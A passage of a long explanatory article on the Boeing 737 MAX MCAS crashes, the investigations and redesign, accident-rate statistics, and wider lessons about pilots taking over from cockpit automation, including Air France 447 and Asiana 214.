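The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was OK. By the last correction the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the Java Sea seconds later.

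### What pilots learned between the crashes

Within ten days of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. They told pilots to treat it as a runaway stabilizer and use the cut-out switches. They added in a note that pilots could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column. Boeing named MCAS in a separate message to airlines a few days later.

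The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House committee later made that estimate public.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. Both vanes worked normally during the takeoff run. Shortly after liftoff the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, according to the EAIB, while the right one never went above 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude displays began to read too low.

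The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. But it was using the same faulty data. The computers had used that data to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the displayed speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. When it disconnected, the aircraft was descending and the flaps were almost up.

The rest took less than four minutes.

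| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | MCAS activates for nine seconds and moves the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force. A ground-proximity alarm sounds. |
| 8:40:14 | The captain trims up for about two seconds, to 2.3 units. |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS activates again. The captain trims up for nine seconds, which stops it early and brings the stabilizer back to 2.3 units. |
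| 8:40:38 | The first officer has twice suggested the cut-out switches. The captain agrees, and the crew most likely uses them now. |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabilizer does not move. |
| 8:41:21 | The aircraft passes 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and the overspeed warning starts. |
| 8:43:11 | The electric trim is working again, and the crew briefly trims up. |
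| 8:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds and moves the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 units. |
| 8:43:44 | The recordings end. |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, as described in the instructions. But the crew used them while the stabilizer was still more than three units below its takeoff setting, so the aircraft still tended to pitch down. The captain asked the first officer to pull with him. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did.

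With the motor off, the pilots could move the stabilizer only with the wheel, which turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer against the force of the air. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working. The force of the air grows with the square of speed, so it rose by about 60 percent as the aircraft went from 267 knots at the first activation to 340. Pulling on the column adds to the load on the screw. The pilots could have eased that load by letting the nose drop briefly, but they were only a few thousand feet above the ground.

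The electric trim worked again, which indicates that one of the pilots had moved the switches back. The brief trim inputs that followed barely moved the stabilizer. After the last MCAS activation, the pilots' combined pull eased from 100 to 78 pounds, and within 3.5 seconds the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. They pulled with up to 110 pounds of force as the dive steepened beyond 40 degrees. The aircraft hit a field at about 500 knots and left a crater ten meters deep.

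### What the investigators found

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, without ranking them. According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they believed Boeing had set off a chain of events that could end in disaster only if other things also failed. Several factors concern the design: MCAS depended on one sensor, Boeing made wrong assumptions about pilots, the manuals omitted MCAS and the disagreement alert did not work. Others concern the miscalibrated sensor, the possible lack of a proper test and the incomplete log entry. The last is the crew's difficulty managing the situation. The investigators found that both pilots had shown related weaknesses in training, including the first officer's trouble with checklists.

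In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, sent the FAA seven recommendations about how manufacturers predict pilots' behavior. It found that none of the three crews that encountered the fault had reacted as Boeing assumed. Each crew faced a shaking control column and several conflicting alerts while the trim was moving. The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider all such alerts when judging whether a crew would respond in time. It also wanted aircraft to help pilots work out which problem to deal with first.

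Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led an international review for the FAA of how the 737 MAX was certified. His team, which included experts from nine other aviation authorities and NASA, reported in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete system, although it affected several other systems. Boeing had not fully updated its certification documents as MCAS became more powerful, and had told the FAA about the changes piecemeal, so the FAA knew too little to judge the design. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who approved parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

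The House committee was harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. The committee had a large collection of internal emails that the accident investigators mostly lacked. These emails are the best evidence that the wish to avoid simulator training influenced decisions about MCAS. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report and Republican members did not endorse it, but its findings on the technical failures agree with those of Hart's team and the NTSB.

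### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

All the investigating agencies accept that MCAS helped cause both crashes, but they disagree about whether it was the only probable cause of the second. The Ethiopian investigators attributed that crash to "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*) and called the MCAS activation unrecoverable.

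American investigators objected strongly to Ethiopia's final report and published their comments separately because the report had left them out (NTSB, 2022). They argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and they wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and failure to control engine power. They also faulted Ethiopian Airlines for not preparing its pilots to use the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash. France's investigators agreed that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

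The agencies also disagree about why the sensor failed. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. American and French investigators said a bird had struck the vane, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The vane contains a heater, and an anti-ice warning came on four seconds after the reading jumped, which fits a broken vane. Either way, a bad reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

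The flight data support part of the American case. The engines stayed at about 94 percent, close to takeoff power, for most of the flight, and the high speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. The captain's first trim correction lasted only two seconds. A longer correction before the crew used the cut-out switches would have greatly reduced the force needed to hold the nose up.

But the aircraft's faulty data made both mistakes easier to make. The automatic throttle should have reduced power after the initial climb, but the bad sensor reading stopped it from receiving valid commands, and the crew got no explicit alert. The captain's display showed 308 knots when the true speed was 332. His stick shaker was also warning of a stall, and pilots learn not to reduce power in a stall. The instructions mentioned relieving the column force before using the switches only in a note, and they did not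 say that the wheel might become too heavy to turn afterwards.

Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told AviationPros that the Ethiopian report was "deeply flawed", though he fully accepted Boeing's responsibility. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that the dispute would let people blame the pilots. These positions are compatible, because the NTSB showed that there was a way to save the aircraft, and its 2019 work explains why a competent crew might not find it. Calling the aircraft "unrecoverable" is too strong for the first minute or two after MCAS activated, but the crew's options narrowed quickly as the speed rose.

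### The redesign and the return to service

Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. After the Indonesian investigation, Boeing said its new software would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. The software changed each feature that had made a single bad vane dangerous.

| | At the time of the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes; MCAS switches off for the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
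| Repeats | Could activate again and again | Activates once each time the angle of attack becomes too large |
| Limit | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, adding up | Never more than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the column |
| Disagreement alert | Worked only with an optional display | Works on every aircraft |
| Training | Short computer course, with no mention of MCAS | Simulator session that includes an MCAS failure |

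Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes can show that one is wrong, but not which one. On an Airbus, the computers have to identify the correct reading to keep envelope protection working. Boeing could use a simpler solution, switching MCAS off when the vanes disagree, because the MAX flies safely without it.

Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November that year, after 20 months on the ground, and European regulators followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed flying it in 2023.

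After the redesign, a failed vane could still set off the stick shaker, as it had on the accident flights, and the crew had no dedicated switch to silence it. European regulators let pilots stop it by pulling a circuit breaker, and pressed Boeing to develop another source of angle-of-attack data.

### Changes still under way

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened certification and set a two-year deadline for new aircraft types to meet modern standards for cockpit alerts. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest MAX models, by then. Congress waived the deadline for both in December 2022 in exchange for safety changes across the whole MAX fleet, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports.

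One change is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other flight data so the computers can check the two vanes against it. The other gives the crew a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. On the two accident flights, a system like this might have identified the bad vane, and the pilots could have silenced the stick shaker, which ran almost to the end.

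The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after requiring new flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, completing certification of all four models (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). The MAX 10 test program included nearly 1,000 flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner to meet all the requirements of the 2020 law, which include closer study of how crews behave.

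That approval set the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the law requires newly built MAXs to have both changes from October 2027 to receive an airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, nobody may operate an older MAX without them. Until then, airlines can keep flying aircraft that have the redesigned MCAS but not the synthetic sensor or the new way to silence false warnings.

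Angle-of-attack vanes still fail for ordinary reasons such as freezing. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed a rule in August 2026 to deal with freezing sensors on 737s, after investigators traced false stick-shaker warnings on the MD-90, a different aircraft type, to frozen vanes.

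## Do the 737 MAX crashes count against automation?

Investigators broadly agreed on what MCAS did, but people still disagree about the lessons. Some conclude that Boeing gave a computer too much power over the aircraft. Others blame ordinary bad engineering, weak pilot training, or a cockpit that didn't show pilots what the software was doing. These four explanations overlap, and each has some evidence behind it. The crashes are strong evidence against the design of MCAS and against relying on pilots to step in when such a badly designed system fails, but much weaker evidence against automation in general.

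### Did MCAS have too much authority?

Sullenberger blamed MCAS's authority when he testified that it could overpower the pilots. Authority here means how far the system could move the aircraft and how hard it was to override. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, made a similar argument at a congressional hearing in December 2019, printed as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). She spoke for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines. She pointed out that under Boeing's own design philosophy, a pilot can always override the automation, and on most Boeings switching off the autopilot is enough. But MCAS worked only when the autopilot was already off, and pulling back on the column did not stop it.

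Pilots could stop MCAS with switches, but if they let it move the stabilizer far enough, the column became too heavy to hold. US certification rules allow an aircraft to require a pull of up to 75 pounds for a short time and 10 pounds for longer. On both accident flights, pilots pulled with more than 90 pounds. Endsley cited an FAA study in which over 60 percent of women, and between 15 and 65 percent of men depending on age, could not manage even the short-term pull the rules allow.

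Authority cannot be the whole explanation, though. Airbus' hard limits have more authority in one respect, because pilots cannot override them, yet Airbus reports no recent fatal loss-of-control accidents among fly-by-wire jets. MCAS was dangerous because a single faulty vane could repeatedly make it use its full authority.

### Was it just bad engineering?

John Lauber's defense of "properly done" cockpit automation implies that MCAS was badly done. The best evidence for this view is that Boeing had already built a safer MCAS. According to Endsley, the version on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker compared two sensors and activated only once.

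Matthew Kiefer, an Air Force engineer on an independent board that reviewed Boeing's repairs for the FAA, also described a problem that better software could solve. Besides comparing the vanes and limiting the trim, the new software tracks the pilot's trim inputs, so that MCAS returns the stabilizer to the setting the pilot chose. The flight control computers also check each other's trim commands and switch off automatic trim if they disagree. Kiefer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the board expected the changes to "vastly improve the safety of the aircraft", provided the remaining checks went well.

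One of Boeing's mistakes, however, is a particular hazard of automation. Boeing relied on pilots to correct a malfunction quickly, although it had reason to doubt that they would. Endsley cited Boeing data on airliners that had flown into terrain over a 17-year period. In 26 percent of cases, the pilots had responded slowly, wrongly or not at all to the ground-proximity alarm. That alarm has one meaning and calls for one action, whereas the MAX crews had several alarms at once, none of which identified the fault. Any designer who relies on a person as the backup can make the same mistake, however many sensors the system has.

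### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the committee, said the pilots were overwhelmed and not to blame. He put much of the responsibility on the Ethiopian government, which owns Ethiopian Airlines, for placing those two pilots in the cockpit. He said the most important safety factor in an aircraft is a pilot who can handle any situation. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA and a former airline pilot, said he had experienced runaway trim himself and that every pilot learns to deal with it by disconnecting the automation, trimming and slowing down.

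Training matters. Endsley cited a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86 percent of the "textbook" emergencies they had trained for, but to only 7 percent of those they had not. Runaway trim was a textbook emergency, but not when it stopped and started and came with a stick shaker and false speed readings.

John Cox, an airline captain who had investigated accidents for 33 years, told the committee that a failed vane caused about seven simultaneous failures or warnings as the aircraft left the ground, which he called "pandemonium". He also knew of informal simulator tests in which European and North American pilots had let the aircraft accelerate well beyond its speed limit. Committee chairman Peter DeFazio said those pilots had known the problem was coming. Informal tests are weak evidence, but these fit Sullenberger's experience in the simulator.

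AVweb's *Two Tragic Accidents And We're Arguing About Sim Time?* notes that both crashes involved foreign airlines and raises the question of whether that is relevant. It also quotes Daniel Carey, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, who had trained pilots in Africa and called Ethiopian's program "world-class". The airlines' nationality is poor evidence either way. US airlines had about a fifth of the MAX fleet, so even if crews everywhere were equally likely to crash, there was about a two-in-three chance that both accidents would involve non-US airlines.

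Better training would probably have improved the crews' chances, but as Endsley says in a clip in Schaper's *How Pilots Interact With Automation*, "it's very hard to train for bad designs". Even if pilots had handled an MCAS failure as well as they handled the textbook emergencies in the NASA study, about one crew in seven would have got it wrong.

### What the pilots could not see

Endsley's main argument was that the cockpit gave the crews no way to understand what MCAS was doing. She told the committee that pilots are most likely to be confused by automation when three things are true:

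- It acts without a command from the pilot.
- The pilot does not fully know how it works.
- It gives little sign of what it is doing or will do next.

MCAS met all three conditions on the Lion Air flight. The crew had no light or message showing that it was active or using a bad reading. The warnings they did receive led them to the wrong checklist. Endsley wanted a display to show each activation, a distinct alert for bad sensor data, and software to filter out misleading alarms.

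This explanation fits the Ethiopian flight less well. Endsley testified that the pilots did not know about MCAS, but Boeing had described it to airlines four months before the crash, and the first officer suggested the correct switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. The crew did lack a clear sign that the automatic throttle had not reduced power. Endsley, who testified before the final report came out, thought they had probably lost track of their speed because they relied on the automatic throttle.

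Her explanation has the widest implications of the four for automation in general. She cited a study of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. Christopher Hart, who led the international review of the MAX's certification, told Schaper that the crashes were "an airplane/pilot problem". He expects more crashes like them, because pilots are less likely to understand automation fully as it becomes more complex.

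### Without MCAS, with a better one, or without pilots

Without MCAS, both aircraft would very probably have landed. The crews would still have had a shaking column and false readings, but the trim would have stayed where they left it. The closest test of this is the Lion Air flight on the evening before that airline's crash, which landed safely after the captain cut power to the trim motor. However, Boeing would have needed another way to meet the certification rule on how the column feels near a stall.

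A well-built MCAS would also have prevented the crashes. On both accident flights, the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed by far more than the redesigned MCAS tolerates, so that version would have shut down before moving the stabilizer.

Removing the pilots from the same aircraft would have made things worse. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, and without those corrections the aircraft would have crashed within a minute or two. The autopilot could not have reliably taken over either, because on the Ethiopian flight it used the same false data as MCAS.

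But nobody would design a pilotless airliner that way. It would not need MCAS, which existed to make the control column feel right to a pilot. Its designers also could not assume that a pilot would correct a malfunction, so they would have to treat it as catastrophic and could not rely on one sensor. They would face the harder problem of writing software that can detect which data are wrong without a crew to fall back on.

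### Qantas Flight 72

An Airbus A330 failed at that task on October 7, 2008, even though it had three angle-of-attack sensors. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. These units process sensor readings and pass them to the other computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably attaching one measurement's label to another's value, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent as an angle of attack.

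The flight control computers had a rule for dealing with bad readings:

1. Normally, they averaged the first two angle-of-attack readings and used the third as a check.
2. If the first or second reading suddenly departed from the others, they ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then returned to the live readings. If another spike arrived at that moment, they could accept it as real.

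On Flight 72, two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers reacted to the false angle by pushing the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, according to the ATSB. It lost 690 feet before he had it climbing again. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, more gently.

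The false data also set off stall and overspeed warnings for the rest of the flight. The captain had already noticed his own speed and altitude displays fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

Redundancy, or carrying spare sensors or computers, helps only if the software uses the spares properly. The A330's two working air data units supplied correct readings throughout. The MAX's second vane also read correctly on both accident flights, but MCAS did not use it. Both aircraft therefore had the data to avoid a dive. A fourth unit on the A330 would not necessarily have helped, because the flaw was in the rule for combining the readings. Airbus rewrote that rule so that one faulty unit could no longer cause a dive.

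The A330's failure was much less dangerous than the MAX's. Each nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, their effects did not accumulate, and the captain had normal control after each one. The ATSB judged a worse outcome very unlikely. The fault was also far rarer, causing a dive once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Assuming a typical MAX flight lasted three hours, MCAS malfunctioned on three flights in roughly two million hours, which is about forty times as often. Flight 72 is evidence that careful engineering makes automation much safer but does not catch every flaw. The captain recognized that some of his instruments were wrong and found others he could trust, which a pilotless aircraft would have to do on its own.

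### How dangerous was the MAX?

KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that the MAX had made 650,000 flights before regulators grounded it. The table uses figures from Boeing to compare that record with the previous 737 generation's and with the MAX's own since its return to service. Because there were so few accidents, the last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each rate.

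| | Flights | Fatal hull losses | Per million flights | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 737s, to end of 2018 | about 100 million | 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| MAX, to the grounding | about 650,000 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.4 to 11 |
| MAX, from its return to end of 2025 | about 6.8 million | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |

Before the grounding, the MAX's fatal accident rate was nearly 40 times that of the previous generation. An estimate based on two crashes is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range is more than twice the high end of the range for the older aircraft. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the probability of two or more fatal crashes in 650,000 flights would have been about one in 770.

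The number of flights is uncertain. Boeing's rate of 4.90 accidents per million flights at the end of 2018, after one crash, implies only about 200,000 flights by then. The total at the grounding may therefore have been below 650,000, which would make the accident rate higher. Industry officials put the rate lower, at about two per million, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The comparison with the older 737 is also a little unfair to the MAX, because new aircraft often have early problems and the older plane's rate averages two decades of flying.

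The ranges assume that accidents happen independently, but these two had the same cause. The shared cause is better evidence that the MAX was not just unlucky than any accident rate is.

### The FAA's estimate

The FAA predicted in December 2018 that there would be 15.4 more fatal accidents, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years, or roughly one crash every three years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). DeFazio said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* reports that an FAA representative later said such analyses often exaggerate the danger.

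The FAA's prediction almost certainly understated the risk. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for about 25 years, the prediction works out to one crash per 7,800 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service that winter, and they flew for about 100 aircraft-years between the analysis and the second crash. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 percent.

The most likely reason is that the analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, an assumption DeFazio criticized at the hearing. Pilots in the NASA study did worse than that in textbook emergencies, and one of the three crews that met the fault survived. The prediction depends heavily on this number. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, all else equal, the FAA would have predicted about 154 crashes. Even after the first accident, the agency repeated Boeing's mistake in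 designing MCAS by relying too heavily on pilots to respond correctly.

A National Academies panel later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The FAA would not discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### The record since the MAX returned

At its old accident rate, the MAX would have had about 21 fatal crashes between its return to service and the end of 2025. It had none, which is strong evidence that the changes worked. The record is too short to prove that the MAX is as safe as the previous 737, because a plane with five times the previous 737's crash rate could also have flown 6.8 million flights without a crash.

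Its most serious accident in that period did not involve automation. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. Boeing lists four MAX accidents in 2025, none of them fatal: a collision with swans, an abrupt stop while taxiing, a rejected takeoff and a collision with an object at cruising altitude.

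The MAX returned to service with new software and newly trained pilots at the same time, so its record since then is not enough to separate their effects. The software probably did more, because pilots no longer have to cope with runaway trim when a single angle-of-attack vane fails.

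## Why do people struggle to take over from automation?

Pilots have to take over when an airliner's automated systems fail, and a takeover can go wrong even when the automation, unlike MCAS, does not counteract their inputs. In 2009 and 2013, crews crashed flyable airliners soon after the automation stopped doing a job it normally did.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who run industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers who see people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automating the rest of the job makes both harder.

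Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice again. Taking over also requires a feel for what is happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but a person who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The job is also harder than normal at that moment, because something has usually gone wrong already.

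Monitoring automation is also hard. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check it. Nobody can follow the computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, so the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also mask a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

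The last irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the first people to supervise automation were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

Bainbridge based her argument mainly on other people's studies of factories, power plants and cockpits. Later experiments and accidents support much of it, some parts more than others.

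### Attention and trust

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited an experiment by Norman Mackworth in which people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. They still caught most of the double steps, so Bainbridge's word for the task, "impossible", is too strong for that result. But the double steps came every few minutes, while a pilot may wait years for a serious failure.

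Airline pilots' attention drifts too. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without computed steering guidance.

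Reliable automation also gives pilots good reason to trust it. The pilots in that experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. At that pace, each of them would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a "major" failure, about once in 160 years. A pilot who checked for it would almost never find it. But airlines make about 38 million flights a year, so if every aircraft had such a fault and flights averaged two hours, some crew would encounter it about twice a day.

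### Which skills fade

Flying by hand takes physical and mental skills, which fade at different rates. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, provided they had learned it well. They were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

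Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether years of automated flying had a similar effect. Their 16 pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience. Each spent about five hours in the experiment, flying arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

The pilots' physical skills had held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. They did much worse when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the navigation computer. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum height. Most had no trouble working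 the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally handles.

The researchers then made instruments fail, after disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
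| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots rarely had trouble noticing a problem, but they struggled to work out what it was and to avoid its consequences. In the airspeed test, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills if they keep following what the automation is doing, but does not prove it, because pilots with weaker skills might find it harder to concentrate. The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown less automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much of the weakness came from automation.

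All 16 pilots had learned to fly without an autopilot or flight director early in their careers. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring result on physical skills may not hold for pilots who get less of that training. Bainbridge raised the same worry about later generations.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The A330 has hard limits that normally make a stall almost impossible.

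An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes. Oncoming air raises the pressure in the tube, and the computers compare this pressure with that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated probes. Ice crystals probably blocked them despite the heating, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

The computers detected that the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The flight controls switched to a backup mode with no stall protection.

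The safe response was easy. In that mode the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the pilots had not pulled or pushed on the stick, and Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed readings was based on holding a suitable nose angle and engine power. Neither co-pilot called for it. The pilot flying made large corrections to keep the wings level and also pulled back on the stick. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing.

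The pilot monitoring said they had lost the airspeed readings and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the aircraft kept slowing down. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full power and pulled back again. The stabilizer then moved ten degrees further nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

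By then the original fault had nearly cleared. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays were correct again within about a minute. The crew now had a different problem, which they never identified.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the stall was so deep that the probes measured less than that. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by wrongly pulling back, which stopped the warning.

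Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and the aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

Investigators concluded that the failure had taken the crew completely by surprise. Part of the problem was a lack of practice. In simulators, the co-pilots had practiced approaching a stall only at low altitude, when they knew it was coming. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. The cockpit also gave them little help, showing a series of messages about the consequences of the fault but none about the disagreement between the speed readings.

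The automation does not explain everything. The captain had left without making clear how the co-pilots should handle the weather ahead, and the less experienced co-pilot was flying. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions without straying far from their flight paths. But investigators found that those crews often failed to use the procedure too, and some had treated stall warnings as false.

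Confusion over false speed readings was not unusual, but 14 of the 16 pilots in the Casner experiment lowered the nose at the first stall warning. A shaking control column alerted them, and volunteers in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Even so, their response suggests that holding the nose up through a stall, as the Air France pilot did, was unusual.

### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco in good weather. Three passengers died. The crew had no failed system to deal with, but they wrongly thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed.

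An automatic throttle has several modes, which are settings that determine what it controls. In one mode it adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed. In another, called HOLD, it leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* traces how the aircraft ended up in HOLD:

1. Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was much too high. The pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to make it descend faster.
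2. The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so it started to climb instead.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The automatic throttle switched to HOLD.
4. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the approach. They continued, and realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. They didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

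Turning off both pilots' flight directors together would have made the automatic throttle control the speed again. The crew switched them but never had both off at the same time, according to the NTSB. Some pilots informally turned both off on other kinds of approach, but Boeing's manuals did not mention this practice.

The NTSB said the probable causes included the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of speed. It listed the automation's complexity, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, and fatigue as contributing factors. Christopher Hart, then the agency's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports.

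The 747 pilots in the simulator may have had a similar difficulty. During arrivals, they missed 8 percent of their assigned speeds when everything was automated, 15 percent when they did everything by hand, and 23 percent when they steered by hand but left the automatic throttle on. With so few pilots, chance could explain the differences, but Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when it works without the autopilot.

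### How often automation figures in accidents

Two crashes can show how a takeover fails, but not how common the problem is. The best evidence on that is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, which included the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports of smaller incidents, along with data from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights.

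| Problem identified in the accident report | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Errors in flying by hand | Over 60 percent |
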